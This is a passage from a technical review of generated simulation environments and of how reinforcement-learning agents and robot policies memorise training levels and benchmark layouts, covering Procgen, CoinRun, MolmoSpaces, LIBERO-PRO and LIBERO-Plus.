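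Holodeck's range has drawbacks. Generating a room took about 3 minutes and $0.20, so 10,000 four-room houses would cost about $8,000 and take 2,000 hours on one machine. The tester also has less control than with ProcTHOR, where they can request more five-room houses without changing any other rule. Changing "bedroom" to "student's bedroom" in a Holodeck prompt might alter the furniture, materials and room size together. The same prompt can also produce a different room each time, and the company that runs the language model may change or withdraw it. A tester who wants to reuse a scene therefore has to save the finished scene, not just the prompt.

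Kim and colleagues regained some control by making the random choices before the language model starts. They used an extended version of Holodeck to create about 110,000 of the more than 230,000 scenes in MolmoSpaces. Their program randomly picks one of 101 scene types, a room count from one to ten, and a description of a fictional person whose tastes can influence the style, then turns these choices into a prompt. This lets them set the share of museums or cat cafés in the collection, although the language model's output still determines what a museum contains. Kim and colleagues also added a relation for arranging objects in a regular grid, because places other than homes often have rows of identical furniture.

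Another way to keep control is to start from a ProcTHOR house and let a language model edit it. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) had a model analyse an agent's route and then move or turn one object at a time to make the house harder. If an edit would move a chair to a spot beyond the bed, the software slides the chair in that direction and stops it just before the two collide. The model sometimes misjudged the effect of its changes, so the researchers showed it an image of the result and let it revise them. This small demonstration used GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers did not train any agents in the edited houses.

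Video world models are neural networks that learn how an environment responds to actions. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes recent ones that generate video and serve as simulators. Yeo and colleagues considered Genie, a system of this general kind. They judged that its scenes were realistic but that prompts gave too little control over the details, so they chose ProcTHOR.

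### Systems that inspect and repair their own scenes

Holodeck designs a room in a single pass. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built systems that repeatedly check and correct a scene, usually by giving several language models different tasks.

*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) uses three models that can interpret images. A designer adds and moves objects, a critic scores the result but can't change it, and an orchestrator decides whether to continue and can restore an earlier version if the scores fall. The models work first on the floor plan, then the furniture, then the wall and ceiling objects, and finally the small objects. SceneSmith makes most of its objects on demand by generating a picture and converting it to a 3D model, so a robot can't have encountered them in training. It takes cupboards and other objects with moving parts from a library, because current 3D generation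 methods don't reliably produce working hinges.

After the models finish placing objects, ordinary physics software separates any that overlap and lets unstable ones fall until they come to rest. In SceneSmith's rooms, 1.2% of objects collided and 95.6% stayed in place during simulation, compared with 12.3% and 31.9% in Holodeck's. SceneSmith's rooms also held more objects, about 71 each compared with 23. In SceneSmith's whole houses, only 79.8% of objects stayed in place.

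People found rooms from the full system more realistic than rooms made without the critic in only 51.8% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Leaving the critic out reduced the cost by 70%, but the rooms had 24% fewer objects.

Pfaff and colleagues also used SceneSmith to test robot policies automatically. A language model turned a task into descriptions of suitable scenes, and another judged whether the robot had succeeded. Its judgements agreed with human ones in 99.7% of 300 cases, but, as the researchers acknowledge, a scorer of this kind can give different answers on different runs. An ordinary policy succeeded in 16% of 100 scenes, and a deliberately weakened version in 12%. Pfaff and colleagues take this as evidence that the test can detect differences in quality. But a difference of four successes could easily be chance, so the result shows that the procedure runs but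 not that it ranks policies reliably.

*SceneBloom* takes its layouts from an image generator, which has learned from a huge number of pictures how people arrange furniture. A language model divides the room into zones, such as a sleeping area and a desk area, and the image generator draws each one. Software then estimates the 3D position of every object in the picture. Errors in these estimates can make objects overlap, and pushing them apart can turn a chair away from its desk. A model therefore records the important relations in the picture, such as which chair faces which desk, before the software separates the objects. The software then restores any relation that the move has broken.

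In 50 test rooms, SceneBloom produced no detectable collisions, and 75.3% of objects were stable. It took 2.7 minutes per room, compared with 1.6 for Holodeck, 74 for SAGE and 313 for SceneWeaver, the last two being agentic systems. Repeated inspection clearly takes a lot of time, and in this comparison it didn't produce better physical results. The comparison did not include SceneSmith, whose stability figure comes from a different test and so can't be used to rank it against SceneBloom.

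A stable room can still be useless for a particular task. If a robot has to put a pen in a drawer, the drawer must open and have space inside, and the scoring program must check the steps in the right order. *A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) describes EmbodiedStudio, a system in which a language model writes the scene, the task and the scoring program together. The model runs them in a simulator and fixes what fails, while a separate reviewer inspects the scene but cannot edit it.

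Zhao and Yang compared six systems on 50 task requests, all running on the same recent language model. They scored how well each scene supported its task from 0 to 100. EmbodiedStudio scored 98.4, SceneSmith 69.3 and Holodeck 11.4. EmbodiedGen V2 came second for physical stability, with 72.7, but scored only 4.2 for task support. Zhao and Yang designed both EmbodiedStudio and the measure, which probably inflates its score. The low task scores for stable scenes are still good evidence that stability and usefulness are separate properties. Removing either the simulator feedback or the reviewer barely changed EmbodiedStudio's task score but lowered its stability score from 80 to about 60.

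EmbodiedStudio also restores some of the control lost by using a written prompt. Once the model has finished, the system freezes the scene and its scoring program, so every policy gets the same test. The scene program can contain ranges, such as where a bowl may stand, so different seeds produce different layouts with the same scoring.

### Catching bad scenes

According to Ye and colleagues, a physics simulator can use a scene only if its shapes are sound, its objects have properties such as mass and friction, its hinges and drawers move correctly, and its files load. In large collections, programs check these requirements.

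ProcTHOR itself checks only whether an agent can move around the finished house. It places an agent inside and finds every point the agent can reach on a grid with 25-centimetre spacing. If any room has fewer than five reachable points, the generator discards the house and makes another from the same specification, because switching to an easier one would gradually fill the collection with small houses. The check doesn't establish that the agent can reach or see any particular mug, so a tester has to verify the goals separately.

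Kim and colleagues needed stricter checks because robots in MolmoSpaces pick things up. They first simulate each scene for about 20 seconds so that loose objects can settle, then run four tests:

- Stability: objects must not keep shaking or drifting after they have settled.
- Intersection: objects must not overlap.
- Lifting: an upward force must raise each loose object by at least 5 centimetres.
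- Articulation: doors, drawers and other moving parts must pass the 70%-of-range test.

The table gives the pass rates in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. MolmoSpaces also includes one replica of a real kitchen, but Kim and colleagues give no pass rates for it.

| Scenes in MolmoSpaces | Number | Stability | Intersection | Lifting | Articulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made rooms | 120 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
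| Houses from placement rules | 12,000 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Houses from placement rules, with added Objaverse objects | 110,000 | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 93.7% |
| Scenes from the extended Holodeck | 110,000 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 99.6% | 65.2% |

The rule-based houses do about as well as the hand-made rooms, so generating scenes doesn't in itself make them unreliable. The exception is articulation in the language-model scenes, for which *MolmoSpaces* reports 65.2% in its table and 63% in its text. Kim and colleagues inspected the failures and attributed most of them to layout. They had arranged large furniture to keep the routes between doors clear and to leave room for many small objects, so a wardrobe might end up where its door hits the next cabinet.

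Pass rates also depend on the simulator. Kim and colleagues repeated the stability test on a subset of scenes in Isaac Sim, a different physics simulator. The pass rate for the hand-made rooms fell from 100% to 92.5%, the lowest of the four sets, while the rate for the language-model scenes stayed at about 95%. Anyone who moves a benchmark to another simulator should run the checks again.

The checks change the scenes as well as grading them. The software deletes the smaller of any two loose objects that overlap, and any loose object that blocks a drawer. This makes the scenes easier to use but removes some of the clutter that robots will face in real homes.

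Some systems also test whether a robot can complete the task. *EmbodiedSmith* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first produces a scene that passes checks on its geometry and on what the robot can reach, but the task may still fail. If the scene caused the failure, a language model edits it, for instance by moving an object closer, and the system tries again. This is a sensible way to produce training examples, but it could bias a test, because only scenes that this particular robot and its planning software can handle survive. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a mild version of the problem. They removed tasks that their standard robot arm could not physically perform, which may favour that arm's type of gripper.

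### Scenes that no agent can solve

An unsolvable scene counts as a failure for every agent, so it lowers the highest score that anyone can reach. If a fraction $u$ of the test scenes has no solution, then

$$\text{measured success} = (1 - u) \times \text{success in solvable scenes}$$

If a tenth of the scenes were impossible, an agent that succeeds in 90% of solvable scenes would score 0.9 × 90% = 81%, and a perfect agent could score at most 90%.

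Cobbe and colleagues designed the Procgen generators to produce solvable levels but did not guarantee that every level would be solvable. They believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are, so unsolvable levels should lower a perfect agent's score by at most 1%. That difference matters a great deal when comparing an agent that succeeds 98% of the time with one that succeeds 99% of the time, but hardly matters while agents fail a third of the levels.

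The articulation results in MolmoSpaces show how much lower the highest achievable success rate could be without checks. If a tester asked robots to open randomly chosen cupboards in the language-model scenes, a substantial share of the attempts might be impossible. That share would probably be smaller than the 35% that failed the check, because a door that sticks halfway fails but may still open far enough for the task. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by confirming that each episode is solvable.

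When every agent runs in the same scenes, impossible scenes don't change the ranking, but they shrink the differences between scores. Agents that succeed in 90% and 80% of solvable scenes would score 81% and 72% if a tenth of the scenes were impossible. Impossible scenes can also distort the generalisation gap. If all the training scenes were solvable and a tenth of the test scenes were not, an agent that succeeds in 90% of solvable scenes in both sets would score 9 points lower on the test scenes.

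## How agents memorise a limited set of game levels

Researchers have studied memorisation mostly in video games, because simulated homes are slow to build and run. A game's generator can produce 100 or 100,000 levels with almost no effort, so researchers can change the number of training levels while keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

### Why memorising works as well as skill

Suppose an agent is learning a game in which it runs to the right, jumps over a pit and collects a coin. In its only training level, the pit is 40 steps from the start, under a dark cloud. The agent could learn to jump when it gets close to a pit, when it reaches step 40, or when it sees the cloud. All three rules earn the coin. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to a reward more likely, so training on this level alone doesn't favour the rule about pits over the other two. In a new level with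 a clear sky and a pit at step 25, only the rule about pits works.

Many of the agents in these experiments choose each action from only the latest image or the last few, so they can't count their steps. They can still memorise a route if the game always responds to the same actions in the same way, because the route then always produces the same images, and each image can act as the cue for the next action.

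*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an incidental cue. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and has to reject the defective ones. If only level 1 has three objects on the line, the agent can identify the level by counting them and reject the triangle, which was the right answer there, without learning what a defect looks like.

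Adding levels makes memorising harder, because the agent has to remember what to do in each one, whereas a single rule about pits works in all of them. The agent also gets less practice on each level. In one of the experiments described below, an agent that never saw the same level twice played about 2 million levels during training. With the same number of attempts, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels would play each one about 125 times.

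Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents can memorise random rewards. In simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, they divided the possible states into three groups and multiplied the reward in some groups by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers. Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards, but agents trained on 100 seeds couldn't. In the pole task, those trained on 100 seeds learned the real reward instead, until the rewards in all three groups were randomised.

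### From one Zelda level to generated levels

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to take a key and leave through a door without being killed. The game came with five human-designed levels, numbered 0 to 4, and the researchers wrote a generator to create more.

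Some agents trained on one human-designed level and others on four. Another group got a new generated level in every episode, always at the highest difficulty. The last group started with easy generated levels, and the generator raised the difficulty by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 after each win and lowered it by the same amount after each loss. The researchers trained four agents with each method and ran each agent 30 times per test. The table gives average scores after 60 million training steps. A dagger marks scores on levels the agent had trained on.

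| Training | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | New generated levels, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Level 0 | 6.97† | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95† | 7.17† | 7.20† | 8.17† | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated, hardest setting | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| Generated, rising difficulty | 2.67 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
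| Highest possible score | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agents trained on level 0 nearly reached the maximum score there, but did worse than random play on three of the other four human-designed levels. This is probably because random movement sometimes leads to something useful, whereas an agent following a route from another level can keep making the same mistake.

Training on generated levels helped, especially on new levels from the same generator. It was less useful for level 4, where agents trained on four human-designed levels scored 1.91, about twice the score of the better of the two groups trained on generated levels. This result comes from only one test level, but it suggests that training on a few levels from the right source can help more than training on an unlimited number from a different one.

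Results in three other games also depended on the generator. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging bullets, agents trained on the hardest generated levels earned 63% of the possible points on new generated levels and 45% to 76% on the human-designed ones. In Boulderdash, a digging game, agents trained the same way earned 28% on new levels of the same difficulty and 10% to 20% on the human-designed levels. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained on levels of rising difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-designed ones.

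To find out why, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels for each game and compared them with the human-designed levels. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels were very different from the generated ones, probably because the generator made more varied, cave-like maps. One human-designed Frogs level had a river in the starting row, a feature the generator never produced. The other four Frogs levels were similar to some of the generated ones, and the researchers could not fully explain why agents failed there too.

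Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) measured the same dependence in *Beyond Specialization*, using a simulated robot that navigates with a laser scanner. Their four map generators kept producing new maps during training, so memorising individual maps was of little use. A policy trained on open spaces with scattered obstacles succeeded on 99.5% of new maps of that kind but only 3.3% of mazes. A policy trained on mazes transferred much better, succeeding on 84.6% of the open maps. Training on all four generators gave an average success rate of 91.5%. The rate in mazes was 76.7%, slightly higher than the 75.1% achieved by the policy trained only on mazes. In this case, combining generators removed the worst failures with almost no loss of performance.

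### CoinRun and random mazes

Justesen and colleagues compared one level, four levels and an endless supply. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) tested numbers of levels in between, using CoinRun, a game much like the pit example. The agent starts on the left and must reach a coin on the far right, and touching an obstacle ends the episode.

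The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another group on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers then measured success over 10,000 episodes on new levels, and repeated the whole experiment five times with different training sets. They also compared two image-processing networks. Nature-CNN is a small, older design with three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and IMPALA-CNN is deeper.

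| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

When trained on 100 levels, Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN both solved nearly all of those levels and about two thirds of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between success on training levels and new levels was 12 percentage points for Nature-CNN and only 2 for IMPALA-CNN. The number of levels needed to prevent overfitting therefore depends on the agent as well as the game.

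Agents needed far more training levels to generalise to new mazes. Each maze was a square between 3 and 25 cells wide, and the agent could see only the 9-by-9 area around it, so it had to remember where it had been. Cobbe and colleagues used the IMPALA network with added memory. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, the figures were 99% and 87%, and a sizeable gap remained at 20,000. The gap closed completely at about 128,000 mazes, when agents solved 99% of both training and new mazes.

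Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting while keeping the training set at 500 CoinRun levels. Several standard techniques helped, such as covering random patches of the image with coloured rectangles. What helped most was making the agent's behaviour more random during training, for instance by sometimes replacing its chosen action with a random one. This fits the idea that agents memorise routes, because a random move takes an agent off its route and into a situation it hasn't rehearsed.

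### Procgen

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues built to test whether the same pattern held more widely. The games include mazes, platform games and space shooters, and two of them, Miner and Leaper, draw on the Boulderdash and Frogs experiments. In every game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has the same 15 actions. The generators set the backgrounds and the look of the objects, along with features specific to each game. In Heist, where the agent collects coloured keys to reach a gem, the generator creates a new maze and places the locks and keys. In BigFish, it sets when and where other fish appear.

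For each game, the researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones.

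Repeating this experiment for every new training method would take too much computation, so Cobbe and colleagues proposed a standard protocol. Agents train on 500 levels at the hard setting for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours on one graphics card per game. A smaller version uses 200 easy levels and 25 million steps, and takes about three hours. They chose 500 because it was close to the point where agents began to generalise. The protocol is therefore useful for comparing methods when levels are scarce, but it doesn't measure how many levels an agent needs.

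To average results over games with different scoring, they rescale each return $R$:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent that trained without seeing the screen, and $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best achievable score. A result of 0 means the agent gained nothing from what it saw.

### A fixed sequence of levels

Many older game benchmarks, including the Atari games, present the same content in the same order every time. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this in Procgen at the easy setting. Every training episode began on the same first level. The agent moved on to the next level each time it completed one, and the episode ended when it failed.

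In most games, agents became good at the first several levels, and their rising scores looked like progress. When the researchers tested them on the same games with the levels in random order, their scores collapsed. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game, so they practised on at most about 20 levels, and they played the first one in every episode. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a fixed order from the effect of having few levels, but it shows that a rising score on a fixed sequence is not evidence of general skill, even if the sequence is in principle endless.

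### Why more levels can raise the training score

In many Procgen games, training scores rose as levels were added beyond a certain number. In supervised learning, by contrast, where a network learns from labelled examples, a larger training set is usually harder to master.

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this in a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered over platforms. The average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, fell to 10.4 with 1,600 and rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2. A likely reason is that agents could memorise 100 levels, but 1,600 were too many to memorise well and too few to teach the general skill.

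Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set contains both easy and hard levels, and skills learned on the easy levels help the agent on the hard ones. Easy levels also help with exploration, since an agent can learn from a reward only after finding one. For eight of the games, the researchers chose a single hard level in which random movement almost never reaches a reward. Agents trained only on that level still scored 0 after 200 million steps.

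### Why some games need more levels than others

Agents generally need more training levels for a game with more variation. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, compared two Procgen games with four tasks from MiniGrid, in which an agent moves around a simple grid, opening doors and picking up objects. About 1,000 levels were enough for similar training and test scores in MiniGrid, whereas the Procgen games needed more than 10,000. Andres and colleagues attribute this to the greater variability of Procgen. Part of the tenfold difference could come from the training method, however, because the Procgen agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps, while the MiniGrid agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps with a method that also imitates the agent's own best attempts and rewards exploration.

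Zhang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because their experiments changed one feature of a task at a time. When a simulated arm had to throw a ball into a box, five training seeds were enough to prevent overfitting. When the researchers added four more boxes and specified which one to aim for, agents still overfitted with 100 seeds. In the pole-balancing task, agents didn't overfit when they received four numbers describing the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, but they did when they received images of the same scene. Images contain many more irrelevant details that an agent can learn to rely on.

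### Network size and design

In Procgen, larger networks did better on new levels, although they can store more and so might be expected to memorise more. Cobbe and colleagues compared Nature-CNN with three versions of IMPALA-CNN, which had the original number of channels in each layer, twice as many or four times as many. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values). With 500 training levels, the larger versions learned faster and generalised better, while Nature-CNN hardly learned at all.

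Later work found that a network's design can matter more than its size. In the original IMPALA-CNN, most of the parameters are in a single layer that receives every position in the processed image separately. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) averaged each feature over the whole image before that layer. Its largest network scored 17% higher than the largest IMPALA-CNN on new Procgen levels, with 35% fewer parameters. Averaging makes the network less sensitive to exactly where something appears on the screen, and the gains were largest in games where the view doesn't follow the agent. This is consistent with the older network using exact screen positions as cues, although the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

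### Results from 2025 and 2026

The thresholds above came from the networks and training methods of 2018 and 2019, so they don't show the limits of current agents. Researchers still use the 200-level protocol. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tests agents on an unlimited supply of levels after the first 200. The number of training levels varies more in the hard setting. Trumpp and colleagues train on 1,000 hard levels, twice the original number, so their results aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

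Garcin and colleagues measured memorisation inside the network. A network turns each image into a set of internal features, $Z$. The mutual information $I(Z;L)$ measures how much those features reveal about which training level the image came from. The researchers relate it to the generalisation gap through an upper limit:

$$\text{GenGap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is a constant that depends on how large the returns can be. By this formula, the gap should shrink if agents train on more levels or if their features reveal less about which level they are in. The formula fails when there is only one training level, because $I(Z;L)$ is then zero and the predicted gap is zero too, but the agents that trained on one Zelda level had a very large gap. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to what reduces memorisation than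 for calculating the gap.

PPO trains a policy together with a critic, which predicts the remaining reward, and the two often share most of a network. Recognising the level helps the critic because the remaining reward depends on what lies ahead. When Garcin and colleagues gave the policy and the critic separate networks, the policy's features contained 20% less information about the level and the critic's contained 35% more. Scores improved on both training and new levels, and the separate networks outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters.

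An agent can also improve after training, without any new levels. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues trained several new networks to copy a finished policy, using varied data from the same training environments. Acting together, the networks generalised significantly better than the original agent. So the number of levels an agent needs also depends on how thoroughly it uses the ones it has.

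Agents can't memorise an unlimited supply of levels, but they can still stop learning. In Kinetix, a collection of generated tasks, agents' scores stopped improving early and then began to fall, even though new tasks kept arriving. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, traced the problem to updates that were too large and based on too little data. They ran more than a million copies of the environment at once, 512 times as many as before, and nearly every copy contained a different task. Agents then kept improving for more than a trillion steps and reached much higher scores. They could therefore learn more from generated tasks than the earlier training method had allowed.

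Agents that train longer on a small set of levels may only memorise those levels better. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 easy levels of Heist, which pays 10 points for finishing a level and 0 otherwise. In a run of 8 million steps, the agents averaged 4.42 on the training levels and 2.88 on new ones. In a run of 25 million steps, they averaged 6.94 and 3.00. The agents in the longer run therefore finished about 69% of their training levels, but did no better on new levels than random actions, which scored 3.15. The longer run also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only cause of the higher training score.

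In easy Heist, Procgen's normalised scale uses an $R_{\min}$ of 3.5 and an $R_{\max}$ of 10, so a score of 3.00 becomes (3.00 − 3.5) / (10 − 3.5) = −0.08. The generalisation gap of 3.94 points does not show that the score is below $R_{\min}$, so Keshari recommends measuring the score of random actions on both the training and the new levels and reporting it with the gap.

The way a tester turns a policy into actions can matter just as much. These policies give each possible action a probability, and the tester can either draw actions according to those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on new levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random actions scored 1.17. In FruitBot, however, taking the most likely action gave higher scores. Keshari examined the published code of 12 earlier projects and found that nine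 used the first method without explicitly choosing it in the test code. Two teams could therefore test the same policy on the same levels and reach different conclusions about whether it had learned anything.

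## How robot policies memorise the layouts of a fixed benchmark

A robot policy can memorise the layout of a tabletop, much as a game agent can memorise a level. The clearest evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions such as "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". By 2025 it was the most widely used test for vision-language-action models, and most of them scored above 95%. Two research groups then changed the test scenes, and the models succeeded much less often.

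### How LIBERO came to test policies on their training tasks

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed the *LIBERO* benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks in sequence and should not forget earlier ones. They wrote a generator that could in principle produce unlimited tasks. It takes sentence patterns from descriptions of everyday human activities, fills in objects from the simulator, picks a scene, sets the region where each object may start, and writes the condition for success. They then used it to make a fixed set of 130 tasks and recorded 50 human demonstrations of each.

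Most later work uses 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the arm has to use location to pick the right one of two identical bowls. In the Object suite, it picks up a different object in each task. The Goal suite keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and changes only what the arm has to do with them. The Long suite contains longer tasks.

Testing a robot on tasks it has already learned makes sense in lifelong learning, because it shows whether the robot has forgotten them. Developers of vision-language-action models use the same tests for a different purpose. They typically train a policy on demonstrations of the tasks, then run it 50 times on each of those tasks. Only the objects' starting positions vary, and only slightly. In an example scene file that Liu and colleagues published, the bowl starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide and always faces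 the same way. If a unit is a metre, as is usual in this simulator, the square is 5 centimetres across.

The training and test scenes are therefore almost identical, and the generalisation gap will be close to zero whether the policy has learned to find bowls or to reach for one spot on the table.

### Changing the scene in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested three models trained on the standard tasks: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, the last being the model that Black and colleagues took into three unfamiliar homes. They ran 50 episodes per task and made five kinds of change:

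- Objects: a different colour, texture or size.
- Positions: the objects stand in different places.
- Instructions: the same request in other words.
- Tasks: a different goal, using objects and actions that appear in the training data.
- Surroundings: a different background or different lighting.

OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had scored above 90% on the standard test. Changing the objects' positions or the task reduced success to zero in several conditions. In the Goal suite with changed positions, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes. Rewording the instructions or restyling the objects reduced success far less, and π0.5 succeeded about 96% of the time with either change.

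A few cases suggest that the policies had memorised where objects stood. In one task, the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the arm still moved to the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still fetched the salad dressing.

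These individual examples don't show how often such behaviour occurs. A more systematic test moved the target object progressively further from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5 did so at about 0.4 units. The policies therefore had some tolerance, since these distances are several times the 0.05-unit range in the example file. If the units are metres, though, the distances are only 20 to 40 centimetres, well within an arm's reach.

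### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. They generated 14,000 altered versions of the 40 tasks, removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, and kept 10,030. The table gives success rates on this final set for π0 and for a version of OpenVLA-OFT (an improved OpenVLA) trained on all four suites. These two policies scored 94.2% and 97.6% on the unaltered tasks. The last column gives results for OpenVLA-OFT after extra training on altered scenes.

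| Kind of change | What differs | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | With extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the main camera | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot start | The arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Language | Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
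| Sensor noise | Blur, fog and similar image defects | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All tasks | | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The layout scores combine two changes that had very different effects. Adding objects to the table hardly affected several of the models, including π0, but moving the target object caused a large drop in performance. The models had learned to ignore clutter but still depended on the target being in its usual place.

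OpenVLA-OFT did well under changed lighting because it has a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes little when the lights do. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out, so the policies weren't simply replaying a recorded movement.

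The language scores also overstated how well policies followed instructions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one in the Object suite, though much worse in the Long suite. When the researchers changed the requested object in the same scene, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original object. If a scene always comes with the same request during training, the policy can infer the request from the image and succeed without learning to use the instruction.

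Fei and colleagues also ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each condition and found that pairs of changes consistently lowered success more than their separate effects predicted. For example, if a new camera position left a policy with 60% of its normal success and image noise left it with 80%, the two together should leave 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, provided that they act independently. Estimating the combined effect from single changes would therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

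### Training for the altered tests

The extra training in the last column of the table used more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. The researchers made them by replaying the original demonstrations' movements in those scenes and keeping the runs that still worked. Most of the improvement came on the kinds of change that the new data covered. The data included new camera positions, and the camera score rose by 37 points, but the score for new starting poses of the arm, which the data left out, rose by only about 9 points, to 30%.

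The new training scenes were very similar to the test scenes. The same program generated both, and their camera angles differed by only 5 degrees. The camera result therefore shows that the policy can handle a range of views after training on that range, but it is weaker evidence about how the policy would handle a kind of change that was absent from its training.

LIBERO-Plus is also fixed, with a stored starting state and seed for each task, so developers can tune to it. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO-Pro & LIBERO-Plus Benchmark* already documents how to run reinforcement learning on both altered benchmarks. Developers who trained a policy on the altered tasks and then reported its score on them would repeat the original mistake of testing on the training tasks, but with a larger set.

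### Scores in 2026

Several papers from the second half of 2026 avoid this by training only on standard LIBERO and keeping the altered tasks for testing. Nearly all their LIBERO scores are above 95%, but their LIBERO-Plus scores vary much more.

*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a policy up to 30 seconds of video of what the robot has just done. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) adds a training step that links what a policy sees to the structure of expert movements. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores the internal computations from successful attempts for reuse. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for a policy called ABot-M0.

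Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the most different approach in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that reasons in text before answering, on LIBERO using reinforcement learning without demonstrations. They compared it with published results for π0.5.

| Policy | Reported by | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
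| π0.5 | Tang and colleagues, from earlier work | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 80.0% |
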